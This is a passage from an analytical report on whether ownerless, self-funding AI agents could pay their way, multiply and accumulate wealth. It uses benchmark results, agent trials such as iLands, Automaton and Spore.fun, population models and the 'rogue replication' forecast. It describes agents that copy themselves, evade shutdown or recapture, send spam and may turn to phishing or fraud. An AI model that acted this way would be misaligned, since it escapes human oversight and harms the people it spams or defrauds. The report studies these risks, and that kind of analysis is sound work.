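Scale Labs puts the average project at $632.60 and the median at $200. If Fable 5 is equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects, it would earn an average of about $100 per attempt (0.158 × $632.60). It would make a profit if attempts cost $60 on average, but not if they cost $120. On projects worth the median $200, it would break even at about $32 per attempt.

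This calculation is generous to the agent because it assumes clients keep sending work after it fails five out of six of them. A sensible agent would check its work and deliver only what was good enough, but current models are poor at this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. So even if the judge passed every good project, only about 35% of the work it passed would satisfy a client. The figure for Opus 4.8 is 44%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client had asked for was malformed. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges often can't use the software well enough to do so.

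The benchmark also leaves out much of what a freelancer does. Scale Labs excluded projects that need direct contact with the client, and the agents don't have to find customers or get them to pay. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in three such benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do the whole job.

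Newer models do better, but they still fall short on realistic work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent paid by the job may earn nothing for work that meets only 65% of the requirements.

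### Longer jobs

In a simple model, the cost of each success depends on the price of each step, the number of steps and the agent's reliability. Suppose a job would take a person h hours, and the agent takes s steps for each of those hours and pays c per step. One attempt then costs c × s × h. If the chance of success is p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, so each success costs c × s × h / p.

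Now suppose the chance of success halves with every H hours of job length, so that p = 2^(−h/H), and clients pay w per hour of human work. The agent breaks even when c × s × 2^(h/H) ≤ w. Rearranging gives the longest job it can afford to take:

h ≤ H × log₂(w / (c × s))

Say a step costs 5 cents, an hour of human work takes 100 steps, H is 10 hours and clients pay $20 an hour. (The first three numbers are invented, but the last is close to the Remote Labor Index, where the average project paid $632.60 for 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour.)

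| Length of job | Chance of success | Cost of one attempt | Cost per success | Client pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hours | 50% | $50 | $100 | $200 |
| 20 hours | 25% | $100 | $400 | $400 |
| 30 hours | 12.5% | $150 | $1,200 | $600 |
| 40 hours | 6.25% | $200 | $3,200 | $800 |

The agent breaks even on a 20-hour job. Halving the price of a step extends that to 30 hours, while doubling H extends it to 40. On this model, an agent taking on longer jobs gains more from reliability than from cheaper inference.

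The table also leaves out the cost of telling a good attempt from a bad one. If a person paid $20 an hour has to review every attempt, and each review takes a fifth of the job's length, then each hour of work costs $9 instead of $5. The longest affordable job drops from 20 hours to about 11.5. This favours work that software can check, such as code with a good set of tests.

The halving rule is the weakest part of the model. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in some fields, such as coding, but it found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index were flat or rose slightly with project length. If p doesn't depend on length, the break-even condition becomes c × s ≤ p × w. At Fable 5's success rate and $22 an hour, an agent can spend at most $3.46 per hour of human work without losing money. The hypothetical agent above spends $5, so it would lose money on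 jobs of any length.

### What agents have earned

Benchmarks don't test agents with real money, so some people have run their own trials. The agent in the Manifund appeal began in August with a server, 21.5 USDC of its owner's money and instructions to pay for itself. A month later its wallet held 22.61 USDC, a gain of 1.11 USDC. At $10 a day, the server cost $300 for 30 days, about 270 times what the agent earned, and the owner paid the difference. The owner puts the ratio at about 125, which doesn't match these figures.

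The agent's work may not have been the problem. According to the owner, it submitted 50 entries for bounties (prizes that people post for completing a task), and none was rejected. Two won first place, one of them against 128 people. All its income came from bounties, and it never sold anything. This is the owner's own account, given in a request for funding, although the wallet's balance is public.

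A more hopeful story is less reliable. Enterprise DNA, a company blog, relays a thread on X about a Japanese research team that gave six agents $600 each and left them alone. Five ran out of money, while the sixth was still running after five months. It looked for bounties on GitHub, bid for jobs on marketplaces for agents and sold books online. Even if this is true, lasting five months doesn't show that the agent paid its way, because an agent with no income could make $600 last that long by spending less than $4 a day.

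The largest experiment is iLands, a platform that the company PawLogic opened in July 2026. According to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), its agents can accept or refuse work and hire each other, and they keep what clients pay them. An agent whose balance runs out becomes dormant but keeps its memory and assets. The agents face something like the break-even condition, although they aren't ownerless in this report's sense because they run on a company's platform.

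Smith (2026) posted the founder's account of the numbers. The platform's unit of account is a credit, also called a "token", and 1,000 credits pay for roughly $1 of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 credits ($3 to $10) and spends about 230 credits (23 cents) a day, so it can last between 13 and 43 days without earning anything. In September there were more than 27,000 agents, and only 173 of them (0.6%) were dormant.

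The other 99% were not necessarily supporting themselves. The founder acknowledged that the company was covering much of the cost, and the population was growing so quickly that many agents would still have been spending their first credits. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* reports the company's figure of more than 89,000 agents in early October. On 23 October the iLands website listed 77,508 active agents. If the larger number includes dormant agents and the smaller one doesn't, at least 13% had stopped by then. However, the company may have changed how it counts.

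Agents can't solve this by trading with each other. When one agent hires another, credits move between them, but their total computing bill stays the same or rises. At 23 cents a day each, 77,508 agents need almost $18,000 a day from outside, either from customers or from PawLogic. Agents also spend credits on things other than trade. During the beta test, when one agent ran out of credits, others spent theirs on lighting virtual candles for it.

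The known sales to humans are small, but even a small sale can cover an agent's bills for weeks. Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, describes buying an essay from an agent called Pip. At the average rate of spending, $8 would last an agent about five weeks. The iLands website features another agent that licensed two songs for $100, enough for more than a year. Other agents have failed to sell their work. Dagens PS reports that one called Wren offered a local newspaper a 700-word article for $75, and that by 29 September it had earned nothing and had five days of resources left.

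Novelty probably accounts for some of these sales. Bronsdon heard about Pip because a philosopher at Google DeepMind posted one of its emails, and the post got more than a million views. Tens of thousands of agents can't all sell the story of being an agent that needs money. Their search for customers also takes up other people's time. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes several unwanted offers of work a day, and Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, calls the tasks these agents do completely useless. An agent that had to pay everyone for the time they spent reading its emails would be much further from breaking even.

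Conway Research's *Automaton* is free software that builds the break-even condition into the program. It creates a wallet, buys computing and follows an initial instruction from the person who launches it. The agent passes through four states as its balance falls. It starts with one of the best models, then switches to a cheaper one and drops non-essential tasks, then cuts inference to a minimum while it looks for any source of revenue, and finally stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent that earns enough can pay for a new server, put money in a second wallet and launch a copy of itself.

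Moving to a cheaper model saves money on each attempt, but it can make each success more expensive. Suppose the better model costs $5 an attempt and succeeds 15.8% of the time, while the cheaper one costs $2 and succeeds 2.5% of the time. Switching to the cheaper model raises the cost per success from $32 to $80. The agent's remaining money would last longer, but the agent would be less likely to earn more.

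Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* notes that Conway mostly combined existing parts, and that nobody had yet verified whether its computing service worked at any meaningful scale. There seem to be no published figures on how many Automatons have survived or how much they have earned. The software includes a command that lets the creator add money, so a long-lived Automaton could be supported by its customers or by its creator. If an Automaton fails, its creator loses the starting money, much of which will have gone to Conway for servers and inference.

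### Whether costs are falling

People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper are often measuring different things. The price of reaching a fixed standard falls when a cheaper model matches what an expensive one could do before. The price of completing a real job can rise at the same time, because agents now take more steps and use more expensive models. Qu and colleagues write that inference prices are falling quickly, but that newer agent programs use so many tokens that they can be very costly to run. Bankless makes the same complaint about agents left running overnight.

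In the Remote Labor Index results, the automation rate roughly doubled between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but the spending cap tripled. If both models spent up to their caps, the cost per success would rise from about $600 to $950. Actual spending may have risen by less. For a project that Opus 4.8 couldn't complete at any price, $950 is still an improvement if the client will pay more than that.

An agent has to live on the difference between its prices and its costs, and cheaper inference doesn't necessarily widen that difference, because competitors can buy it too. Suppose a blog post costs 8 cents to produce and sells for 10, and then the cost drops to 1 cent. If the price stays at 10 cents, the surplus per post rises from 2 cents to 9. If competition pushes the price down to 1.5 cents, the surplus falls to half a cent, and the agent has to sell four times as many posts to earn as much as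 before.

### Competition from agents with owners

The main objection to self-funded ownerless agents is that they must compete with agents owned by companies. A company can run the same model on the same task, and it has a bank account and a legal identity and can sue customers who don't pay. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that agents have trouble using ordinary banks and would depend on suppliers that accept cryptocurrency. If owned agents can do the work more cheaply, they can lower their prices until an ownerless agent no longer covers its costs.

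The standard reply is that an ownerless agent has nobody to pay, so it can survive at zero profit, where an owner would close the business. This is true, but the advantage is small for an agent that rents everything it uses. Suppose an agent spends $168 a week and keeps $500 in reserve. An owner who wants a 10% annual return on that $500 needs $50 a year, or about 96 cents a week. The ownerless agent can therefore charge about 0.6% less. A slightly worse deal on inference, or one customer in a hundred who doesn't pay, would wipe that out. The advantage would be larger for an agent that owned expensive chips, because an owner would want a return on those too. (Whether keeping all its earnings lets an agent's wealth grow faster in the long run is a separate matter.)

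Avoiding the cost of supervision could save more. Half an hour of supervision a week would add $10, or 6%, to the agent's weekly cost if its owner values that time at $20 an hour. But an owner can also leave the agent alone, and presumably supervises it only when the improvement is worth the time. Qu and colleagues add that a more independent agent would lose less when a platform suspends its account, but an owner could also build an agent that moves between platforms.

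An advantage gained by breaking the law is harder for owners to match. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent adjusting its behaviour to raise revenue may find that spam, phishing or other illicit work pays better than honest work. An identifiable company that did the same would risk its assets, but an ownerless agent can lose only what someone manages to seize. Conway's rules for its agents forbid spam and fraud, but someone who launches a different agent can leave those rules out. So if ownerless agents have a cost advantage, it may be mainly in work that legitimate owners avoid.

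An agent that only breaks even on average also needs luck to survive. Suppose its weekly result typically varies by $100 in either direction, and it has $500 in reserve. If the weeks are independent, its balance is a random walk and will eventually reach zero. Half of such agents would run out of money within about 55 weeks. With an average surplus of $32 a week, as in the blog example, the chance of ever running out is only about 4%. This uses the standard approximation e^(−2μB/σ²), where μ is the average surplus, B the reserve and σ the weekly variation.

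An owner can lend an agent money after a few bad weeks, but an agent without an owner needs some other insurance. Copies of an agent could insure each other by sharing a wallet. If each copy kept its own $500 reserve, half would run out of money within 55 weeks. If 100 copies pooled their reserves and their bad weeks were independent, it would take more than a century for half of such pools to run out. But copies of one agent are likely to sell the same thing on the same platforms. If a bad week for one is a bad week for all of them, the pool lasts no longer than a single agent would.

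## How many ownerless agents could exist

The number of ownerless agents at any moment is a stock, which new agents join and others leave. If both flows are steady, the stock settles where exits match entries:

stock = entries per year / exit rate

The exit rate is the fraction of the stock that leaves each year. At 50% a year, an agent lasts two years on average, so the stock also equals entries per year times average life in years.

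The number of ownerless agents can grow in four ways. A person can release one deliberately, a principal can die or lose the keys to one, a founder can put one in a company that has no members, and an ownerless agent can copy itself. The number falls when agents run out of money, when someone shuts them down, or when someone takes control of them and becomes their owner.

### An orphaning example

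Suppose there are one million self-funded agents, 1% of them lose their principal each year, and 5% of those stay solvent without one. That adds 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500 ownerless agents a year. If agents leave this group at a rate of 50% a year, its size levels off at 500 / 0.5 = 1,000, or 0.1% of the original million. Starting from zero, it would reach about 390 after one year and 920 after five.

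These inputs are illustrative, and the first is generous. It is far above iLands' 77,508 agents and the 386,665 registered identities that Jin and colleagues counted, and many of those probably don't support themselves. If only 10,000 agents support themselves, the same percentages give a stock of 10 ownerless agents.

The 1% is easier to defend, because a little under 1% of the world's population dies each year, though the rate is lower among people of working age. Hu and Fangting add that an agent can also lose its principal when its owner loses the keys, or when its owner is a DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members make decisions by voting on a blockchain) whose members stop voting. Their paper is speculative design, which explores a possible future through invented documents, so it contains no measured rate for any of the three.

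Owners can also plan ahead. Hu and Fangting describe a real proposal, ERC-7878, that lets the owner of crypto tokens record a will and appoint executors. They also imagine a standard, dated 2035, that does the same for agents. A named heir gets the first claim, then verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few people vote, the agent passes to a commons. If people used a scheme like this, it would lower the 1% figure, probably most for profitable agents, because those are the ones heirs want.

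The 5% is low, even though a self-funded agent already pays its bills, because principals supply more than money. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a trial of six agents meant to live for themselves, reports that the researchers had to create accounts, repair failures and implement changes that the agents asked for. It also reports that a model that is good at solving a problem someone gives it is much worse at finding the problems it needs to solve to keep itself going. An agent that has just lost its principal has to find those problems itself.

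Most orphaned agents would also run ordinary software. OpenClaw, the program that Masumori and colleagues adapted, came with an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resource acquisition. An agent that still follows such an instruction may make little effort to keep running without its owner.

The 5% also has to account for the control test, which an orphaned agent fails if its only copy is on one company's server. For agents on ordinary cloud accounts, 5% could be far too high.

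### Release, and companies without members

Deliberate release requires someone willing to give money away. Masumori and colleagues eventually allowed their agents $15 a day. At that rate an agent costs $5,475 a year, which an endowment of about $137,000 earning 4% a year would cover indefinitely. A hundred enthusiasts who each gave that much could therefore create a hundred long-lived agents, even if none of the agents ever earned any money.

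Most people who launch an agent would rather be paid, so most released agents would probably enter the broad count only.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that existing US law might allow a limited liability company (LLC) with no members, as an LLC's owners are called. A founder would set up an LLC whose operating agreement commits it to follow a program's decisions, then resign as its only member. If the company survives the resignation, the program in effect controls a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue.

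It is doubtful that an LLC without members would survive. Under the uniform act that a number of states have used as a model for their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern treats this rule as a default that the operating agreement can override, but a court could decide that a company with no members defeats the purpose of the statute. A legislature could also settle the question by making the 90-day rule mandatory.

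Even a valid company of this kind might fail the control test, because a state can dissolve the company and a bank can close its account. An agent that also had its own wallet could carry on after that, but one that kept everything in the company's name probably couldn't. Each company needs a human founder, so the legal route is a type of deliberate release, and adding it to the total separately would count the same agents twice. Having a company might still keep an agent running longer, because an agent that can sue, for example, would lose less to customers who don't pay.

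### How long agents last

Masumori and colleagues gave each of their six agents $600 in spring 2026 and planned to let them run until the money was gone. None earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers paid the allowance of $15 a day to keep them running. The first outside income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance, for a book of essays that one of the agents had written.

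This is probably the trial behind the Enterprise DNA story in the previous section. If so, the researchers were paying the surviving agent's bills, which explains its long life more simply than income from bounties and book sales does.

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed a larger family of agents, Spore.fun, which a team at the crypto company Phala Network launched on 25 December 2024. Spore.fun began with one agent that issued its own crypto token and used the proceeds to pay for computing. If an agent's token reached a total value of $500,000, the agent could create offspring, each with its own token. An agent that missed this target within a set period, such as 14 days, shut itself down.

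The original agent had two offspring, and the next three generations numbered six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone, while the original was still running. Hu and Rong describe traders, some of them automated, who bought up new tokens the moment they launched and left little for ordinary buyers. Demand for such tokens also fell. The developers wrote several patches to protect new agents from the traders, so the agents weren't surviving entirely on their own.

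None of these agents was ownerless, since Masumori and colleagues could halt any of theirs and Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch. Still, the trials give a rough idea of how long an agent without a sponsor might last. Applying their figures to the orphaning example, with its 500 entries a year, gives much smaller stocks.

| Source of the estimate | Average life | Stock at 500 entries a year |
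| --- | --- | --- |
| $600 at $15 a day, with no income | 40 days | 55 |
| Spore.fun's descendants | Under 144 days | Under 200 |
| The orphaning example | 2 years | 1,000 |

The Spore.fun row needs careful interpretation because the experiment's rules terminated agents that missed a target. A descendant with a token worth $300,000 would have been terminated even if the token covered its costs.

Averages from small trials can also miss the few long-lived agents that could make up most of the stock. Suppose 99% of new ownerless agents last 40 days and 1% last 20 years. With 500 entries a year, the stock is about 154, of which 100 are long-lived. Even if one agent in ten were long-lived, a sample of 19 (Spore.fun's 13 descendants and the six in *OpenLife*) would have about a 13% chance of including none. The trials show that the typical agent dies quickly, but they don't put a tight limit on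 the stock.

The original Spore.fun agent may be one of the durable ones. Its wallet held $114,072 when Hu and Rong checked. If all of that could become cash, and if the agent cost $15 a day to run, it could last almost 21 years without earning anything more. (Some of the balance may have been in tokens that it couldn't sell at the quoted price.)

With no owner to correct it, an agent's behaviour drifts as its memory grows and its models change. Hu and Fangting expect selection to favour agents whose behaviour happens to be profitable, so that these are the ones still running after a few years. If so, agents would become less likely to shut down as they age, and the average lifespan of a new agent would be a poor guide to how much longer a five-year-old one will last.

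The exit rate is also a sum, so the 50% in the example might consist of 30% insolvency, 15% shutdown and 5% recapture. Halving insolvency would raise the stock from 1,000 to about 1,430, while ending recapture would raise it only to about 1,110.

Rich agents are the least likely to go broke, but they may be the most likely to acquire an owner because people have more reason to recapture them. Hu and Fangting compare ownerless agents to wild animals, which under an old legal rule belong to whoever catches them, and predict that people will offer bounties for recapturing agents. Nobody would spend much effort recapturing an agent with $50, but a balance of $114,000 would attract heirs, creditors and thieves. A thief who empties the wallet but can't direct the agent hasn't recaptured it, though the agent will probably become insolvent.

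Insolvency isn't always final, because anyone can top up a frozen agent's wallet, but revivals make little difference unless they are common. If 500 agents entered each year and 30% of active agents went broke each year, about 2,400 would be dormant after ten years. Reviving 1% of those a year would add 24 agents to the 500 new ones.

### When agents copy themselves

Copying behaves differently from the other entries because it grows with the stock. Let R be the average number of copies an ownerless agent makes over its whole life. If R is below 1, the stock settles at:

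stock = (entries per year × average life) / (1 − R)

The 1,000 agents in the example become 2,000 if R is 0.5, 10,000 if it is 0.9, and 100,000 if it is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, there is no steady state, and the population grows until it runs short of customers or chips, or until people start removing copies faster.

This test is stricter than Qu and colleagues' test for Level 3, because a lineage must also be able to replace, without anyone's help, copies that run out of money.

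Spore.fun's generations show how quickly R can change. The first agent had two offspring. Those two averaged three each, the next six averaged 0.67, the four after that averaged 0.25, and the last had none. The early growth came during a boom in speculative tokens, when two of the new agents' tokens attracted large sums almost at once. Extrapolating from the first two steps would have predicted explosive growth, but each later generation was smaller than the one before.

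The 14 agents in the family had 13 offspring, an average of 0.93 each. Any family that starts with one agent and stops at 14 has the same average, so the figure does not show that this family was close to sustaining itself.

A copy also needs starting money. The blog-writing agent in the previous section had a surplus of $32 a week on optimistic assumptions, so it would need about 19 weeks to save $600 for one copy. The agents in *OpenLife* would have used up their own $600 in under six weeks. An agent could give its copy less, but the copy would then have less time to find work.

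*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) studies whether a network of agents that starts from one human-launched server can survive and grow without further help. Its tests ran the real software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server rental market. Such tests can show that the copying works and that the accounts balance under the assumed prices, but not how many real customers would pay, so R in a live market is still unknown.

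### Which input matters most

The inputs for entries from orphaning and the average life are all multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the stock. Some inputs are more uncertain than others. Each row of this table changes one input and keeps the others as they were in the example. The low and high values are judgements, not measurements.

| Input | Example | Low value and stock | High value and stock |
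| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-funded agents | 1 million | 10,000 gives 10 | 10 million gives 10,000 |
| Fraction that lose their principal each year | 1% | 0.3% gives 300 | 5% gives 5,000 |
| Fraction of those that stay solvent and no one can stop | 5% | 0.1% gives 20 | 20% gives 4,000 |
| Average life | 2 years | 40 days gives 55 | 20 years gives 10,000 |
| Copies per agent over its life (R) | 0 | 0 gives 1,000 | 0.9 gives 10,000, and 1 or more gives no steady state |

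R matters most because it is the only input that can turn a small, steady population into a growing one. When R is too low for growth, the number of self-funded agents has the widest range of the remaining inputs. The annual rate of orphaning has the narrowest, so a better estimate of how often owners die or lose their keys would improve the forecast very little.

The expected stock of ownerless agents is well below one if the first four inputs are all at their low values, and 2 million if all four are at their high values. That range is too wide to support a single central forecast. The high numbers require several favourable conditions at once, including millions of agents that already earn enough to cover their own costs.

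### The ceiling set by compute

The number of ownerless agents can't exceed the number of agents the world's chips can run, which is the available compute divided by the compute each agent needs. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed on a common type of calculation with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

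Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

The number of agents this much computing power could support depends on how much computation each one uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. An H100 can theoretically do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 10% of that in practice, it produces about 1,000 tokens a second, enough for 100 agents at 10 tokens a second each. Sixteen million chips could then run 1.6 billion agents. This estimate leaves out the sometimes large amount of computation needed to reread each task's history.

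Agents' budgets give another estimate of how many could exist. Epoch AI reports that chip rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would raise the first section's invented price of $2 per chip-hour to $2.60. At that rate, a chip costs $62.40 a day, which equals the combined daily budgets of about four agents at $15 each or 271 iLands agents at 23 cents each.

The last column of the next table shows how many agents the x402 market could pay for. It starts from the $1.6 million a month that the a16z partner estimated after removing wash trades, and makes the very generous assumption that ownerless agents earn all of it and spend it all on chips. That would keep about 1,100 chips running at $2 an hour, or about 840 at $2.60.

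| What each agent uses | Agents per chip | Ceiling on 16 million chips | Agents that $1.6 million a month could support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight chips, like the trader in the first section | 1/8 | 2 million | 105 |
| $15 a day, as in *OpenLife* | 4 | 67 million | 3,500 |
| 10 tokens a second | 100 | 1.6 billion | 84,000 |
| 23 cents a day, as on iLands | 271 | 4.3 billion | 229,000 |

In every row, the physical ceiling is about 19,000 times the number of agents that the money could support, so a shortage of customers would limit the number of agents long before a shortage of chips did. If the money is only the $5,000 to $11,000 a month that Hodge attributes to likely agents, it would support 11 to 24 agents at $15 a day each.

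The gap is probably widening. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold because newer chips suit that work better. If the operating stock grew 2.6-fold during 2026, it would reach about 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and 840 chips would be 0.002% of it.

In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the smallest of five leading developers, SpaceXAI, was using about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is roughly 730 times as many as the x402 money could rent. The five together used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million.

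These companies also compete for the same chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute, quadruple their use every year while the world total triples, and hold about 80% within five years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue for long without a transformed economy. Even if it did, the remaining fifth would be about 60 times larger than all the compute available to others today, so ownerless agents would be more likely to face high prices than a shortage of chips.

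A price rise could still remove many agents at once. A 30% rise would take the blog-writing agent's weekly costs from $168 to $218, more than the $200 it earned. Every agent with a similar margin would start losing money in the same week. The model's steady exit rate doesn't allow for this.

Agents also depend on a small number of companies for compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If a few large owners adopt the same restrictions on which customers they accept, shutdown rates would rise across much of the agent population at once, and a population that took five years to build up could shrink by half in a month.

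### A forecast of one million

Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a branch of the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, describes "rogue AIs" that copy themselves and run without human oversight. In this scenario, they start spreading in mid-2026, after a developer releases a sufficiently capable model that anyone can download. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026 and about one million in early 2027.

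Ånestrand's definition is close to the broad count. In November 2026, 70% of the rogue AIs exist to make money, and most of those send some of it to the people or companies that launched them. Ånestrand still calls them rogue because nobody can control them. Of the 70,000 money-makers, only those that pay no one would qualify for the strict count, which is fewer than 35,000. Some of the other 30% of rogue AIs might qualify too. These are agents for cyberwarfare (20%), agents with miscellaneous goals (7%) and destructive agents (3%).

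A lack of compute would not have prevented this. At $15 a day each, 100,000 agents would need about 24,000 chips, or 0.15% of the 16 million. Money is a much bigger obstacle. The agents would cost $1.5 million a day, so in 35 days they would spend as much as all the x402 payments that Hodge found in about 16 months. Many of the agents in the scenario earn money illegally, which wouldn't appear in x402 data, but together the agents would still need to earn enough to cover their costs.

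The scenario's figure of 100,000 agents by November 2026 is probably far too high. Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sovereign agent in April, and the six agents in *OpenLife* earned a total of $5 in about twelve weeks, with help from their creators. To reach 100,000 by November, agents would have needed to become profitable and begin copying themselves within months. In the scenario, governments have also set up teams to hunt rogue AIs by then, and there has been a brief public panic, so its population could not easily stay hidden. A much smaller hidden population is harder to rule out.

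The forecast was more accurate about what people would try. Ånestrand expected people to send agents out with starting funds in cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more, and Conway's Automaton is free software for doing roughly that. Like Qu and colleagues, he expected most money-making agents to keep paying their launchers. The number of agents he forecast wasn't absurd either, since iLands alone listed more than 77,000 by late October, although the company can stop them.

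It is too early to check the forecast of one million agents in early 2027. Growing tenfold in the five months from November to April means doubling about every six weeks. If agents lasted only 40 days on average, and copying alone produced the growth, each would have to make about 1.6 copies before it stopped running. Spore.fun's agents exceeded that rate for two generations, during a boom, and then fell well below it.

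## How a small share of wealth would grow or shrink

The share of the world's capital that agents without human principals end up holding depends on how fast their wealth grows compared with all other wealth, and on how much wealth passes between them and everyone else. The number of agents is a poor guide to this share, because a million agents with $100 each own $100 million in total, and one long-lived agent that invested well could own more.

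### The share equation

Let A be the total wealth of ownerless agents and H all other wealth, which people own directly or through companies, charities and states. With no transfers between them, A would grow at rate a and H at rate h. Each year a fraction i of H passes to ownerless agents (the inflow rate), and a fraction c of A returns to human ownership (the recapture rate). So:

dA/dt = a·A + i·H − c·A

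dH/dt = h·H − i·H + c·A

The ownerless share is s = A / (A + H). The transfers cancel out in the total, which grows at a·s + h·(1 − s), the average of the two growth rates weighted by wealth. The share changes by whatever A gains, as a fraction of the total, minus what it needs to keep pace with the total:

ds/dt = a·s + i·(1 − s) − c·s − s·[a·s + h·(1 − s)]

Writing g for a − h and collecting terms gives:

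ds/dt = g·s(1 − s) + i·(1 − s) − c·s

The first term is compounding. It depends only on the difference between the growth rates, so if all wealth doubles every year, compounding doesn't change the share. The term includes the factor s because ownerless wealth must already exist to compound, and 1 − s because the wealth of a group that owns nearly everything can't grow much faster than the total. The second term is wealth arriving from human owners, and the third is wealth going back to them.

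Ordinary trade counts toward g. Customers' payments to an agent raise g, and the agent's spending on inference lowers it. That spending doesn't count as recapture, even though the money usually goes to a company with human owners. Recapture covers seizure, legal claims, theft and fraud, while inflow covers gifts, deliberate releases and the wealth of orphaned agents.

If i and c are both zero, the ratio of ownerless to human wealth is multiplied by e^(gt) over t years. For the ownerless share of total wealth to grow from one in a million to one half, this ratio has to grow about a millionfold, which takes 13.8 / g years.

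| Growth advantage (g) | From one in a million to 1% | From one in a million to one half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points a year | 307 years | 461 years |
| 5 points | 184 years | 276 years |
| 10 points | 92 years | 138 years |
| 50 points | 18 years | 28 years |

If the world's wealth is about $500 trillion, one millionth of it is $500 million. That is a high starting point, since agents without human principals may not exist yet.

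Suppose ownerless wealth has no growth advantage, and each year 0.1% of human wealth passes to it (i) and people recapture 10% of it (c). Its share of all wealth settles at i / (i + c) = 0.001 / 0.101, or just under 1%, where yearly inflow and recapture each equal about 0.1% of all wealth. Starting from zero, the share gets halfway there in about seven years.

With all three terms, a small share follows ds/dt ≈ (g − c)·s + i. It takes off only if g exceeds c (strictly, c + i, but i is usually tiny). If g is less than c, the share levels off near i / (c − g). In the last example, a growth advantage of 5 points would raise the plateau from 1% to about 2%. The ratio g/c works like R, the number of copies each agent makes, in the previous section.

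The share can grow and still level off below all wealth. With no inflow, it levels off at 1 − c/g, where g is the growth advantage and c is the rate of recapture. With a growth advantage of 15 points and 10% recapture, that is a third of all wealth.

### What sets the growth advantage

In the simplest case, a pool of capital grows each year at its rate of return, times the share left after tax, times the share of after-tax income saved. Suppose human-owned capital earns 5% a year, 20% of that goes to tax, and the owners spend half of the rest. The capital then grows 2% a year. The next table compares this with ownerless capital that has a saving rate of 100%.

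| Ownerless agents' return | Tax on it | Growth | Growth advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | 5% | 3 points |
| 5% | 20% | 4% | 2 points |
| 3% | None | 3% | 1 point |
| 2% | 20% | 1.6% | −0.4 points |

People also save from their wages. If those savings add 1% to human wealth each year, every figure in the last column falls by one percentage point.

At ordinary rates of return, having no owner to pay therefore adds a few percentage points a year to the growth of an agent's wealth. An agent that earns 5% can't gain more than 5 points by saving all of it. An advantage of 50 points would have to come almost entirely from better investments or more profitable work, which agents with owners would also be looking for.

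An agent also has to pay its own running costs, which reduce its savings just as an owner's spending would. At the *OpenLife* allowance of $15 a day, a year's running costs equal 27% of an agent's wealth if it has $20,000, but about 0.5% if it has $1 million. A poor agent could easily save a smaller share of its income than a human family does.

A human owner can also copy the strategy by telling an agent to reinvest everything for decades. Suppose 10% of human wealth is in such funds and grows at 5%, while the other 90% grows at 2%. Ownerless wealth that starts at one millionth of the total and also grows at 5% never exceeds about one in 100,000, because the human funds always hold 100,000 times as much. Its growth advantage over human wealth as a whole starts at 2.7 percentage points and shrinks towards zero as the funds make up more of human wealth. The 276-year figure assumes that human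 owners don't invest this way.

*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, an informal LessWrong post, argues that wealth could become extremely concentrated. In its scenario, everyone hands their money to equally capable AI agents. Whichever pool compounds fastest keeps buying the next best business, and it never becomes too big to manage because agents can copy themselves. But every agent in the post invests for human shareholders. The post also emphasizes starting capital and early access to the best models, and ownerless agents would begin far behind in both. So even if the argument is right, it mostly predicts concentration among human owners.

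### Who ends up with the wealth

Economists study a general form of this problem as "market selection". In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley review this work, including their own 1992 result. In that model, traders repeatedly buy assets that each pay out if a particular event happens. Each trader has a savings rule, which sets how much of its wealth to invest, and a portfolio rule, which divides the investment among the assets. If one trader's rules give its share of wealth the highest expected growth rate, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader has the highest possible rate if it saves at least as large a fraction of its wealth as anyone else and divides its investment according to the events' true probabilities.

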